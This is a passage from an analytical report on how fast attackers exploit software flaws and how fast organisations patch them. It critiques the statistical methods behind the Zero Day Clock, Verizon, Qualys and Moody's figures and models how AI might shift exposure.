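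A better test starts from the Clock's 2018 row, since the example was not designed to match the Clock. A steady pattern reproduces that row if, of the flaws attackers ever exploit, 13.5% are exploited by publication day and the rest after an exponential delay averaging 2,625 days. The table below shows what the Clock's figures would have been in May 2026 if that pattern had continued. It treats all of a year's flaws as published in the middle of the year or, for 2026, in the middle of the period so far.

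| CVE year | Clock's median (days) | Median with no change | Clock's zero-day share | Share with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 771 | 771 | 19% | 19% |
| 2019 | 485 | 684 | 22% | 20% |
| 2020 | 231 | 588 | 23% | 22% |
| 2021 | 68 | 482 | 31% | 24% |
| 2022 | 68 | 365 | 34% | 27% |
| 2023 | 5.3 | 237 | 42% | 32% |
| 2024 | 0.5 | 96 | 48% | 41% |
| 2025 | 0 | 0 | 54% | 58% |
| 2026 | 0 | 0 | 68% | 86% |

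The exact numbers depend on the assumed exponential shape, but the medians of zero for 2025 and 2026 are no evidence of faster attacks. Attackers whose speed had not changed would also have produced them, along with even more zero-days than the Clock found. The fall between 2018 and 2024 does need another explanation. Most of it came before AI could do much to help write exploits, and there are four main candidate explanations.

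The delay between a flaw's publication and its first recorded exploitation can appear to shrink because the catalogues that record exploitation started late. CISA's catalogue began in November 2021, and VulnCheck was founded that year. Suppose attackers used a flaw within days of its publication in mid-2018, but the only date on record is the first day of CISA's catalogue. The recorded delay would be 1,221 days. For flaws published in mid-2019, mid-2020 and mid-2021, the same error gives 856, 490 and 125 days. The apparent delay falls by about a year for each year of publication, even if attackers got no faster.

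Such errors are common. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that 1,041 of their 3,756 exploitation dates were days when someone had listed or imported a batch of flaws, and that the attacks had begun earlier, often by years. The Clock uses the dates of exploit code to correct its early years, but its early and late rows then measure different events. Catalogues that started late are probably the largest cause of the decline up to 2021. They are a weaker explanation for the drop from 68 days for 2022 to 5.3 for 2023, because CISA's catalogue was running throughout both years.

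**Wrong disclosure dates.** Jericho, the pen name of Brian Martin, objects that the Clock counts from CVE records, which make n-days look like zero-days when the records are late. This may be partly why the Clock has over three times as many zero-days for 2024 as Flashpoint's database. VulnCheck sells data that include actual disclosure dates, but someone at the company told Jericho that the Clock does not use them.

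Jericho suspects that the chart mainly shows skewed data, but concedes that this is nearly impossible to prove without the raw data. The criticism of the disclosure dates casts more doubt on the level of the figures than on their trend. If CVE records were equally late every year, the measured delays would be too short by a similar amount each year. The records would have to be getting later to cause a decline in those delays.

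**Changed coverage.** More honeypots and more firms reporting attacks on WordPress plugins add flaws whose exploitation is caught early. Such additions move the median delay a lot when the share of zero-days is near 50%. In 2022, 34% of the flaws were zero-days, so the median was the delay that 24% of the remaining flaws fell below. In 2023, 42% were zero-days, and only 14% of the rest fell below the median. At 50% the median is zero, however slowly attackers exploit the other flaws. A rise of a few percentage points in the zero-day share can therefore remove most of the median delay.

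Some of the remaining decline may reflect real acceleration, though the Clock can't show how much. Gerlach cites Mandiant's 2023 sample as independent support, but attackers exploited the n-days in that sample no faster in the first month than those of 2018–19.

### Grouping by date of attack has its own error

An analyst can avoid truncation by grouping flaws by when attackers first used them instead of when they were published. Flaws first used in the first half of 2026 can be any age, including ones published in 2015. The VulnCheck median that fell from 120 days to 80 uses this grouping.

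The growing number of published flaws is a problem here. If the number published grows by 45% every half-year, there are less than a quarter as many two-year-old flaws as new ones. Today's attacks then mostly target young flaws simply because there are so many of them, and attacks on young flaws have short delays.

With steady exponential growth at a daily rate *r*, a true mean delay of 500 days becomes an observed mean of 1 / (1/500 + *r*). If growth is 45% per half-year, *r* is about 0.00204 and the observed mean is about 248 days, roughly half the true mean, even though no flaw has been attacked any sooner.

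Garrity reports that the number of CVEs grew by 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. A single jump has a much smaller effect than sustained growth. If publication had been flat beforehand, one half-year at the higher level would lower the 500-day mean only to about 450. Growth therefore likely contributed to VulnCheck's falling median, but probably does not explain all of it.

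### Fixed windows and survival curves

The simplest remedy is a fixed follow-up window, which counts only the events within the same number of days after each flaw's publication. Suppose that 10,000 flaws are published each year and attackers eventually use 200 of them, with the same delays as in the first example. They use 68 of each year's flaws, or 0.68%, within 31 days of publication. An analyst gets that figure whether the year ended a month ago or eight years ago, and correctly concludes that nothing has changed.

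*Ties at the Top* (2026), which compares two ways of ranking flaws by urgency, follows flaws for 180 days to see whether CISA lists them. A fixed window gives every flaw the same follow-up time but does not correct for the delay between an attack and its listing. A flaw attacked on day 20 but listed on day 200 counts as having no event.

The Clock's table includes the shortest possible window, the day of publication. Multiplying each year's exploited flaws by its zero-day share gives about 52 flaws exploited by that day for 2018, 153 for 2022, 212 for 2023, 298 for 2024 and 261 for 2025. Truncation cannot have caused the rise up to 2024, though better recording could have. Dividing these counts by Resilient Cyber's approximate number of CVEs published in each year since 2022 would give the share of all published flaws that were exploited by publication day.

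| Year | CVEs published | Exploited by publication day | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 25,000 | 153 | 0.6% |
| 2023 | 29,000 | 212 | 0.7% |
| 2024 | 40,000 | 298 | 0.7% |
| 2025 | 48,000 | 261 | 0.5% |

The chance that a newly published flaw was under attack on its first day did not clearly rise over the four years in which the Clock's median fell from 68 days to zero. The 2025 figure may still rise as investigators discover old attacks.

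A fixed window discards everything that happens after it closes. A survival curve keeps that information by using each flaw for as long as anyone has watched it. The usual method is the Kaplan–Meier estimator:

S(*t*) = product of (1 − *d*/*n*) over all times up to *t* at which an event occurred

Here *d* is the number of events at a given time and *n* is the number of cases still under observation just before it. A case is "right-censored" if analysts stop watching it before its event happens, and it counts towards *n* until they stop. Censored cases are in the data with an incomplete delay, whereas truncated cases are missing altogether, as unexploited flaws are missing from the Clock.

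The research firm Cyentia works through the method using 1,000 records of flaws on companies' machines, of which 750 had been fixed and 250 were still open. On day 0 the companies fixed 10, leaving 99% open. On day 1 they fixed 27 of the remaining 990, so the share still open was 0.99 × (1 − 27/990), or 96.3%. Another 23 flaws were open on day 1 but had no later observations, so they drop out and the calculation for day 2 starts with 940.

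Two shortcuts give misleading answers on the same data. Counting only the fixed flaws gives a mean of 70 days and a median of 20. Treating every open flaw as fixed on the day it was last seen gives a mean of 108 days and a median of 24. Cyentia warns that all four numbers depend on how long someone has been collecting data. Calculating a mean from the survival curve requires further assumptions, because the longest-lasting flaws in the sample were still open.

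*Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) applies the same estimator to flaws in the Linux kernel, treating those still unfixed at the end of the study as censored. An analyst measuring exploitation this way would have to include every published flaw and treat those with no known attack as censored on the last day of observation.

The Clock's site has a chart labelled as a survival curve, but it includes only flaws that have been exploited. Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (2026) takes the chart to mean that no flaw from 2026 remains unexploited after six weeks, compared with about 24% for the year before. A curve drawn only from exploited flaws always falls to zero, however, and it falls quickly when the flaws are recent. If the chart included all published flaws, the curve would level off at around 98% or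 99%.

### What VulnCheck's 31-day counts show

VulnCheck has published figures that are close to a fixed-window count. Garrity grouped exploited flaws by the half-year in which their CVEs were published and found that roughly 200 from the first half of 2026 were exploited within 31 days. Garrity calls this in line with "2024 (196) and 2025 (194)" and concludes that early exploitation is holding steady.

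The labels look like full years, but the 2025 figure of 194 must cover only half of one, because VulnCheck's chart for the whole of 2025 has 336 flaws exploited within 31 days. *State of Exploitation 1H 2025* (Garrity, 2025) reports 432 exploited flaws for January to June, of which 32.1%, or 139, were exploited by publication day. If the 194 covered the second half of the year, the first half would have had 142 flaws exploited within 31 days. Only three of those would have been exploited between day 1 and day 31, against 77 in the second half. The 194 therefore almost certainly covers the first half of 2025, and the 196 presumably covers the first half of 2024.

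This leaves about 142 for the second half of 2025. The number is approximate because the chart groups flaws by when VulnCheck added them, while the 194 comes from a grouping by publication date. The two groupings should nearly agree for flaws exploited within a month.

Garrity also reports that the ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published CVEs fell from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. This ratio doesn't measure the chance that a given flaw will be exploited, because the 495 exploited flaws in the numerator include many published years earlier. The denominator contains only new CVEs, and most of the eventual attacks on those CVEs have not happened yet. When publication surges, the ratio falls even if every flaw is as likely to be exploited as before.

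Dividing the 31-day counts by the CVEs published in the same half-year avoids that mismatch. The ratio of 1.4% implies about 35,000 CVEs in the first half of 2026, and growth of 45% implies about 24,000 in the second half of 2025. Subtracting those from Resilient Cyber's total for 2025 leaves about 24,000 for the first half of that year.

| CVEs published in | Number | Exploited within 31 days | Share |
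|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 24,000 | 194 | 0.8% |
| Second half of 2025 | 24,000 | about 142 | 0.6% |
| First half of 2026 | 35,000 | about 200 | 0.6% |

Attackers did not exploit a larger share of new flaws within a month in 2026 than in 2025. But Garrity's conclusion that early exploitation has not kept pace with publication depends on comparing the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2025. From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, the number of flaws exploited within 31 days rose by about 40%, almost as fast as the number of CVEs. People who install fixes therefore have more urgent ones to deal with each month.

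The 2026 count is also slightly too low. Flaws published in late June had been public for less than 31 days when the half-year ended, and evidence of attacks often surfaces late. If additions during days 1 to 31 were spread evenly over the six months, about half a dozen June cases would be missing, though late reports could add more.

A more serious limitation is that the mix of flaws in the denominator may be changing. If AI tools are helping researchers publish thousands of flaws that attackers have little use for, the share exploited within a month could stay flat while attacks on the most valuable targets speed up. A better test would apply the same 31-day count only to products that attackers consistently go after, such as firewalls and other devices at the edge of a network. Comparisons between AI-discovered flaws and others, including those from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, also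 need a fixed window, because most of the AI-discovered flaws are only months old.

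## Measuring how fast fixes are written and installed

Defenders wait first for the vendor to write a fix and then for administrators to install it, and different records cover the two stages. To measure how long vendors take, analysts need vendors' bug trackers and security advisories, along with the reporting dates that researchers publish. To measure deployment, they need scans of real machines for the vulnerable software, either from inside an organisation's network or from the internet. The three large series discussed below start counting when a scanner first detects the flaw or when CISA lists it, rather than when the fix comes out, so none of them measures deployment time exactly.

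### How long makers take

*Talos* (2017), which proposes workarounds for flaws that have no fix yet, found that software makers fixed 43% of the flaws in its sample within a week of disclosure but took more than a month to fix 33%. This count starts at disclosure, so a maker that has known about a flaw for months looks quick if it releases the fix soon after the announcement. The count can also stop too early, because the first fix may be incorrect. Nine of the flaws took between two and six attempts to fix correctly, and the last attempt for one flaw in the file server ProFTPD came 96 days after the first.

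There is little evidence on how long makers take to fix flaws that are already under attack. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found 59 flaws whose first recorded fix came after the first evidence of exploitation, with a median gap of 7.6 days and a maximum of 489. But for 50 of the 59, the evidence of exploitation was a catalogue listing, and the fix was often a downstream one, such as another supplier's repackaged version. Only five had a directly observed attack. Their median gap was 22.7 days, but five cases are too few to establish a typical delay.

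Downstream suppliers add a stage that neither interval captures well. Android phones run a version of the Linux kernel, so a kernel developer's fix must pass through Google's Android branches before it reaches a phone. *Aftershock* (2026) reported a median delay of 21.5 days for the monthly Android branches, with a quarter of cases still unpatched after 60 days. For Google's own Pixel phones the median was 181 days, though this came from only eight pairs of flaw and device. During those months, anyone can study the published fix before the phone's owner can install it.

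### Three medians for flaws on the same list

The best-known deployment figures come from the telecommunications company Verizon, the scanning firm Qualys and the credit-rating agency Moody's. All three cover flaws listed in CISA's catalogue, but their median deployment times range from 9 to 87 days.

| Series | Systems | Start | End | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualys | Over 10,000 organisations | First detection | Flaw closed on one machine | 9 days |
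| Verizon | Over 13,000 organisations | First detection | Flaw fully patched | 43 days |
| Moody's | About 9,500 rated issuers, internet-facing systems only | First detection from outside | Flaw no longer visible from outside | 87 days |

The Qualys median, from *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026), counts each flaw on each machine as a separate case and excludes every case that was still open when the data ended.

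Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) uses a stricter end point than Qualys. If an organisation has fixed a flaw on 399 of 400 laptops, Qualys counts 399 closed cases, while Verizon counts the flaw as unfinished. The median time for "full resolution" of a flaw rose from 32 days to 43 in 2025, and the share of flaws that organisations fully remediated fell from 38% to 26%. Organisations had partly remediated 58% and had not started on the other 16% (Blizine, 2026).

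In April, Moody's published its median of 87 days in *Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region* (Moody's, 2026). A Moody's report in October repeated the figure. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) notes that the October report used data from February, so it provides no new evidence about patching later in 2026.

Much of the gap between Moody's and Qualys's figures probably comes from the kinds of machine they observe. Moody's relies on internet scans by its affiliate Bitsight, which can detect only about 35% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue. These scans cover web servers, firewalls and remote-access gateways but few laptops. In Qualys's data on 52 prominent flaws, the median time to close a flaw on laptops and other user devices was consistently under 14 days. For infrastructure it was months, including 125 days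 for a flaw in Oracle's WebLogic server and 232 days for one in Cisco's IOS XE network software.

Moody's also includes flaws that remain open, which lengthens its median. Some flaws it counts as fixed may not be, since unplugging a machine or putting it behind a firewall also hides the flaw from outside view. This could make issuers look faster at patching than they are. But Moody's concedes that it can't always separate an issuer's own systems from those of its users, especially at universities, which could make issuers look slower.

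The 87-day median is the most relevant of the three for judging attacks over the internet, because it covers systems that attackers can reach directly. The 9-day median mostly reflects how fast organisations fix the machines that are easy to fix.

### How patching averages mislead

Leaving out open cases makes patching look faster than it is. Qualys reports the nine-day median for November 2024 to October 2025, but 35% of all cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw. In Cyentia's sample, closed cases had a median of 20 days, but about 36% of flaws were still open after three months.

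Counting only open flaws makes fixes look slower than they usually are. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports that between 86% and 97% of the open critical and high-severity flaws at 1,293 firms had been open for at least 90 days. This is weak evidence of how fast the firms usually fix flaws. Suppose a company finds 100 flaws a month, fixes 95 the same day and takes two years to fix the other five. At any time it has 120 open flaws, and 105 of them, or 88%, are more than three months old.

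A "fully remediated" rate counts only cases where every affected machine has the fix, so it falls as organisations grow. If each machine has a 98% chance of getting the fix within the study period, independently of the others, an organisation with 48 affected machines has a 38% chance of fixing them all. With 67 machines, the chance is 26%. Those percentages are Verizon's figures for the two years, yet administrators in this example are equally reliable in both. Real machines are not independent, since one failed update can stop hundreds of them, but the example shows that a modest increase in the number of machines per flaw could cause the drop from 38% to 26%.

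Scanners also miss machines that nobody has enrolled in the scanning system, such as a forgotten test server or a contractor's laptop, and nobody is likely to be patching those either. Qualys excludes records that its customers have marked as "ignored", so a flaw that a customer decides to live with can disappear from the statistics while it is still open. Both gaps make deployment look faster than it is.

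### Whether installation slowed in 2025

The median time to fully patch a flaw in Verizon's data rose by 11 days, to 43, but the real slowdown may have been larger. The median most likely covers only the flaws that organisations fully patched, because those made up only 26% of the total and so half of all flaws could hardly have been patched by day 43. If so, organisations had fully patched 13% of all flaws by day 43, compared with 19% by day 32 the year before.

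This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone worked more slowly. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports that the median organisation had 16 CISA-listed flaws to patch, up from 11. At the overall rates of 38% of 11 flaws and 26% of 16, that organisation would have finished patching about four in each year. A longer queue also raises the median wait. If a team fixes one flaw at a time and spends four days on each, the median flaw is fixed on day 24 when 11 arrive together, and on day 34 when 16 do.

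Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon blames the slowdown on the number of flaws, and adds that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research. AI therefore probably did not cause most of the slowdown. But if Verizon is right, AI tools that find more flaws will increase the backlog of unpatched flaws even if no attacker uses AI.

Qualys contributed data to Verizon's report and published a longer analysis of its own, based on about a billion records. The table shows the percentage of cases still open at each point after CISA listed the flaw. Each year runs from November to October.

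| Days after listing | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |
| Total cases (millions) | 68.7 | 120.8 | 295.8 | 527.3 |

In the last year, patching got worse at every point measured. Over the whole period, though, it improved at every point except day 7, so organisations generally install fixes faster than they used to. The first year is a poor baseline, because CISA's catalogue had just opened with hundreds of older flaws, but patching also improved at every point from 2022–23 to 2023–24.

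Part of the latest decline comes from counting from the day CISA listed each flaw. On that day, 80% of cases were still open in 2023–24 and 86% in 2024–25, a difference that accounts for about two thirds of the gap at day 7. Organisations may have been slower to patch before listing, or CISA may have listed flaws sooner and left them less time, as the fall in Rapid7's median time from publication to listing suggests. When Qualys counts from first detection instead, the share open at day 7 rises only from 58.3% to 60.2%.

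The starting date does not fully explain the slowdown. Of the cases open on the day of listing, 34% were still open at day 28 in 2023–24, compared with 41% a year later. Either organisations took longer to patch comparable machines, or more of the cases involved hard-to-patch machines.

Qualys, which sells automated patching, attributes the decline to volume outgrowing what manual work can handle. But in its own table, patching improved in 2023–24 even though volume grew by 145%, more than in the following year. A capacity limit could still explain both years if organisations reached it only in 2024–25, but a change in the mix of machines could also explain them.

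Short follow-up, the problem that distorts the Zero Day Clock, also affects two of Qualys's other conclusions. One is that organisations closed cases faster than ever, which Qualys infers from a fall in the average time from detection to closure, from 32.0 days to 23.6 in the last year. But this average covers only closed cases, so it does not yet include recent cases that will take two years to close.

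Qualys also concludes from the flat end of the latest curve that about 47 million cases are stuck. Between days 280 and 364, the share still open fell by only 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1.3 the year before. But Qualys published the analysis in May 2026, so it could not have followed any flaw listed after May 2025 for a full year. The published counts imply that Qualys treated cases still open when its data ended as open at day 364. Many may have closed since. In 2023–24, organisations eventually closed 4.4 million of the 15.1 million cases that were open after a year. The comparisons at days 7 and 28 are much more reliable, because nearly all the flaws had been on the list for that long.

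### Setting patching times against attacks

Qualys also compared when organisations closed 52 CISA-listed flaws with when attackers first used them, and found that the average organisation was slower than the attackers on 88% of the flaws. Faster installation could not have changed most of these results, because attackers used 26 of the flaws before disclosure and another three on the day of disclosure. Defenders had some time to act on the other 23, and were slower than the attackers on about 17 of them.

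Even for those 17, the comparison is between the average time thousands of organisations took to patch and the time of the first attack on any of them. The first known attack on the WebLogic flaw came 71 days after disclosure, while the average organisation took 242 days to close it. An organisation that patched on day 100 did so after the first attack but may never have been a target. Qualys also warns that the 52 flaws may be unusually prominent, because it chose those with complete attack histories.

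Moody's compares its median of 87 days, counted from detection, with Flashpoint's mean of 44 days from disclosure to exploitation. This is another kind of mismatch, because the two figures are different types of average and are measured from different events.

Exposure in machine-days is a better basis for comparison. Qualys calculates it for Follina, a flaw in a Microsoft support tool that attackers triggered through Word documents. The average affected organisation had about 400 vulnerable machines.

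| Period | Exposure (machine-days) |
|---|---|
| 30 days of attacks before disclosure | 12,000 |
| Disclosure to day 23 | 6,200 |
| After day 23 | 14,600 |

By day 23, about 230 of the 400 machines had the fix. If the organisation had patched those 230 on the day of disclosure, it would have avoided only about 2,300 machine-days of exposure, or 7% of the total, because the other 170 would have stayed unpatched for just as long. A large improvement in the median can therefore leave most of the exposure in place. But a machine-day during a mass attack is more dangerous than one a year later, and one on an internet-facing server is more dangerous than one on an unused laptop.

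### Why installation takes so long

Installing a fix on a laptop usually means a download and a restart, and central software can do it overnight. But restarting a company's main firewall may disconnect everyone behind it, so administrators test the update on a spare system, agree a time with the departments that depend on the device, and prepare a way to reverse the change. Qualys attributes the long delays in patching infrastructure to scheduled change windows, limits on downtime and manual updates.

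Coordination between teams adds to the time it takes to install patches. In Ponemon's *Costs and Consequences of Gaps in Vulnerability Response* (2020), a survey of security staff, 88% of respondents said they had to coordinate with other teams to patch, which delayed the work by an average of 12 days. They also lacked a shared view of their organisation's systems and could not take critical ones offline to patch them quickly.

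Some organisations choose to delay installing fixes. The IT Nerd (2026), in *66% of billion-dollar companies knowingly leave critical vulnerabilities unpatched*, reports the vendor Chainguard's survey of 1,300 security leaders. Among leaders at companies with over $1 billion in revenue, 66% said their company knowingly left critical vulnerabilities unpatched at least sometimes, compared with 27% at companies with under $250 million. The larger companies blamed operational disruption (48%) and competing revenue priorities (46%), while 59% of the smaller ones had trouble testing patches. The difference in attitude is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because a company with 50,000 machines is more likely than one with 500 to have left at least one unpatched on purpose.

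In factories and other industrial sites, an update can interrupt a physical process, so it has to wait for planned maintenance. Moody's, citing the US standards agency NIST, adds that updates may not exist for older equipment. Faster patching doesn't help the owner of an unsupported device, who can instead replace it, isolate it from the network or accept the risk.

Organisations have reason to fear that a patch will break something. The US National Security Agency had an outage in November 2026, which the director of national intelligence attributed to hurried patching (Associated Press, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, November 2026). Organisations were racing at the time to fix flaws that AI had found. An outage can do more harm than the attack the patch was meant to prevent, particularly if attackers would never have reached the unpatched system. Better testing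 tools could therefore speed up deployment more than orders to hurry.

### Whether deadlines speed up patching

CISA's new Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 26-04 orders federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. According to Moody's, CISA recommended 21 days for most catalogue entries as of April 2026. Qualys's curve for 2024–25 implies that about 45% of cases were still open after 21 days, though most of the organisations it covers probably did not have to meet CISA's dates.

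Moody's provides some evidence that could support deadlines. The median time to fix was 59 days for listed flaws that ransomware gangs had used, 87 days for listed flaws overall and 107 days for unlisted ones. CISA recommends faster action on flaws used by ransomware gangs, but companies have good reason to prioritise these flaws whether or not CISA sets a date.

Regulated industries also do better. In an average month of 2025, 41% of Japanese financial institutions had a listed flaw that had been visible for at least 45 days, compared with 85% of other Japanese companies. Moody's links the gap to formal cyber rules for finance and to the older systems that the other companies run. Australia had the lowest exposure even among issuers with large internet footprints, which Moody's attributes to close coordination between Australian regulators. These comparisons suggest that supervision helps,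 but they do not separate the effect of a deadline from that of money, newer equipment or better staff.

Qualys's data are less encouraging. In each of the four years, between 58% and 64% of cases were still open a week after detection, despite growing regulatory pressure. Qualys interprets this as a limit on what people can do by hand. If it is right, agencies will meet a three-day deadline only by automating updates, testing less or temporarily blocking access to the vulnerable system.

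A patching deadline that starts when a flaw is listed in the catalogue offers limited protection, even if everyone meets it. Attackers have already used the flaw somewhere by then, so prompt patching protects only the organisations they have not reached. An agency that was already compromised must also find and remove the intruder, because the patch does not do that.

The Verizon, Qualys and Moody's data end before BOD 26-04 took effect. To measure the directive's effect, analysts could compare federal agencies with similar state or foreign bodies on the same flaws and devices, before and after June 2026. They would need to count outages as well as unpatched machines, since an agency can meet a deadline by skipping tests that prevent outages.

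## Working out what AI would change on each side

AI could speed up attackers, defenders or both. Working out how many machines would be at risk in each case requires the whole patch deployment curve and the date on which attackers get a working exploit, not just a median time for each side.

### Exposure as a function of both sides' speed

Let S(*t*) be the share of affected systems still without the fix *t* days after its release, and let *X* be the day on which attackers get a working exploit. The share of systems open on that day is S(*X*). Adding up the open share over all later days gives the exposure in days per system:

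exposure = ∫ S(*t*) d*t*, from *t* = *X* onwards

The simplest assumption is exponential patching, in which administrators fix the same fraction of the unpatched systems every day. With the 43-day median from Verizon's data, S(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/43), and the exposure is about 62 × S(*X*).

| Exploit arrives | Patch median (days) | Systems open on that day | Exposure (days per system) |
|---|---|---|---|
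| Day 30 | 43 | 62% | 38 |
| Day 5 | 43 | 92% | 57 |
| Day 0 | 43 | 100% | 62 |
| Day 5 | 21.5 | 85% | 26 |

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) defines the exposure window as the remediation time minus the time to a working exploit, or zero if the exploit comes after remediation. With an exploit on day 30, calculating this for each system and then averaging gives the correct figure of 38 days. Subtracting 30 days from the median patch time of 43 days gives only 13 days, about a third of the true exposure, because the median doesn't reflect how much longer some systems take to patch.

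Whether the open share or the exposure matters more depends on how attackers work. If an attacker scans the whole internet on day 5 and breaks into every vulnerable system, halving the median patch time protects only about 8% of those systems. If attackers work through their targets slowly, the same improvement cuts exposure by more than half, from 57 days to 26.

Getting an exploit one day earlier adds S(*X*) days of exposure per system, which is never more than one day. Moving the exploit from day 30 to day 5 raises exposure by half, but moving it from day 5 to day 0 adds only 8%. Once exploits arrive before most systems have the fix, attackers gain much more by using more flaws than by getting exploits sooner. On Chauvin's figures for 2025, if attackers had used all 4,000 or so critical flaws instead of about 240, total exposure would have been 17 times as high, even with exploits arriving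 no earlier. The number of attackers matters too, because with more of them, each open system is more likely to be found before its owner fixes it.

An attacker who discovers a flaw independently can start attacking long before a fix exists, while every system is still open. A head start of 300 days brings the exposure to 362 days per system. AI that finds new flaws could therefore help attackers more than AI that only speeds up turning published fixes into exploits.

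The number of flaws already affects defenders. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that organisations fixed 63.7 million cases in 2025 before CISA listed the flaw, 30% more than the year before. But the total number of cases grew by 78%, so the share fixed before listing fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

### Systems that stay unpatched

Under exponential patching, almost every system has the fix within a year. In practice, some never get it. Suppose that 16% of systems never do and the rest follow the same curve as before:

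S(*t*) = 0.16 + 0.84 × 2^(−*t*/43)

After about 103 days, most of the systems still vulnerable will never be patched. The 16% is the share of listed flaws in Verizon's data that organisations had not addressed at all. They will eventually fix some of these, so the figure is only illustrative.

If some systems are never patched, average exposure grows without limit, so the calculation needs a cut-off. Over the first year, with an exploit on day 5, exposure averages about 106 days per system. Halving the median patch time for the 84% of systems that do get patched lowers this to 80 days, a cut of 24%, compared with 54% if every system were eventually patched. Owners can reduce the exposure from never-patched systems only by replacing them or taking them off the internet.

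Measured curves also have a longer tail than the exponential one. Joining the points of Qualys's 2024–25 curve with straight lines gives about 70 days of exposure per case in the year after listing. About half of that exposure comes after day 91, compared with 23% on the exponential curve.

The formula counts every open day equally, though attackers lose interest in a flaw over time. According to the blog jcmunera, Verizon found that the chance of attackers exploiting a listed flaw again drops by roughly half at 30 days. If attacks halve every 30 days from day 5 onwards, halving the median time to patch prevents about 35% of them. Many attacks come too early for faster patching to stop.

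Flaws also differ in how soon they get an exploit, and many never get one. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) accounts for this by multiplying the share of systems unpatched on each day by the share of flaws with an exploit by then. Its curves come from older studies, in which half of systems typically had the fix after about 100 days. In the model, the exploitable share of systems peaks at 41% on day 55 and is still 8.5% after a year.

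That level overestimates real attacks because it counts exploit code, and attackers are not known to have used most of it. The comparisons between scenarios are more useful. Instant exploit writing raises the exploitable share a great deal, but instant patch writing barely lowers it because makers have already written most patches by the time of disclosure. Installing patches five times as fast helps defenders more than instant patch writing does, and it greatly shortens exposure even when exploits are instant.

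### When flaws compete for patching time

The exposure formula treats each flaw separately, but each flaw takes longer to patch when more are waiting. Queueing models can represent this delay. In the simplest example in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026), flaws join a queue and leave it when defenders patch them or attackers first exploit them. Defenders have a fixed capacity, while the rate of attack grows with the number of open flaws. In this example, AI multiplies some of the rates by four.

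| Case | New flaws per unit of time | Patching capacity | Exploits reported | New flaws minus capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 2.06 | 2.5 |
| AI on both sides | 20 | 10 | 8.24 | 10 |
| AI for attackers only | 20 | 2.5 | 13.23 | 17.5 |

The last column is a check on the results. In the long run, as many flaws must leave the queue as join it, so attackers must exploit at least the flaws that defenders lack the capacity to patch. The reported rates are below this minimum, which suggests a calculation error. In both columns, though, exploits rise fourfold when both sides have AI and by more when only attackers do.

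Both increases depend on the assumption that AI also quadruples the rate at which new flaws arrive. If attacks and patching became four times as fast but only five flaws arrived per unit of time, defenders could patch ten in that time and attackers would exploit about 0.1. The model therefore gives no reason to think equal acceleration favours attackers unless AI also makes flaws arrive faster.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* models the number of attackers working on each flaw. Attackers arrive independently or because others are already working on the flaw, and each one exploits it once and then leaves. The group's growth rate is the rate at which each attacker draws in others minus the rate at which attackers leave.

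The two rates that matter for defenders are how fast they discover a flaw and how much patching capacity they have left after keeping up with new flaws. The expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if both rates exceed the crowd's growth rate. The top two rows of the table below come from the paper, and the other two follow from its formula.

| What doubles | Crowd growth | Defender discovery | Spare patching capacity | Expected exploits per flaw |
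|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| Arrival and recruitment of attackers, defender discovery, patching | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | Unbounded |
| All of these and exploit speed | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 6.6 |
| Exploit speed only | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 7.5 |

In the second row, patching has become fast enough, but defenders still discover flaws too slowly to keep ahead of the crowd of attackers. The expectation is unbounded because a few flaws stay open so long, and attract so many attackers, that they raise the average without limit. In reality, the number of vulnerable machines would limit it.

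The bottom row shows that faster exploitation doesn't necessarily lead to more exploits. Faster attackers leave sooner, so they draw in fewer others. This assumes that an attacker leaves after one exploit. Someone with an automated exploit is more likely to move on to the next machine, in which case greater speed means more break-ins. In another version of the paper's model, attackers' interest fades, and the number of exploits rises with speed if recruitment is weak but rises and then falls if recruitment is strong.

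Long patching delays are also a problem for the threshold between finite and unbounded risk. Yun and colleagues studied 4,410 flaws in 260 open-source projects and found many more very long patching times than an exponential curve predicts. If the chance of a long delay falls only as a power of its length, as their fits suggest, any steady growth in the crowd makes the expected count unbounded, so the exact position of the threshold means little.

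Faghani's model adds the connections between machines by simulating 260 systems in which unpatched flaws make it easier for an intruder to spread from one to the next. If AI finds real flaws faster than defenders can patch them, the backlog grows and staff get worse at picking out the urgent ones. The paper says that separating systems can reduce the spread more than faster patching does. However, in its own test with flaws discovered eight times as fast, doubling the patching capacity lowered the risk score to 0.66, while separation left it at 0.83. Doing both gave 0.62. The inputs are all invented, so the test cannot show which measure a real organisation should adopt first.

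### Whether thorough searching favours defenders

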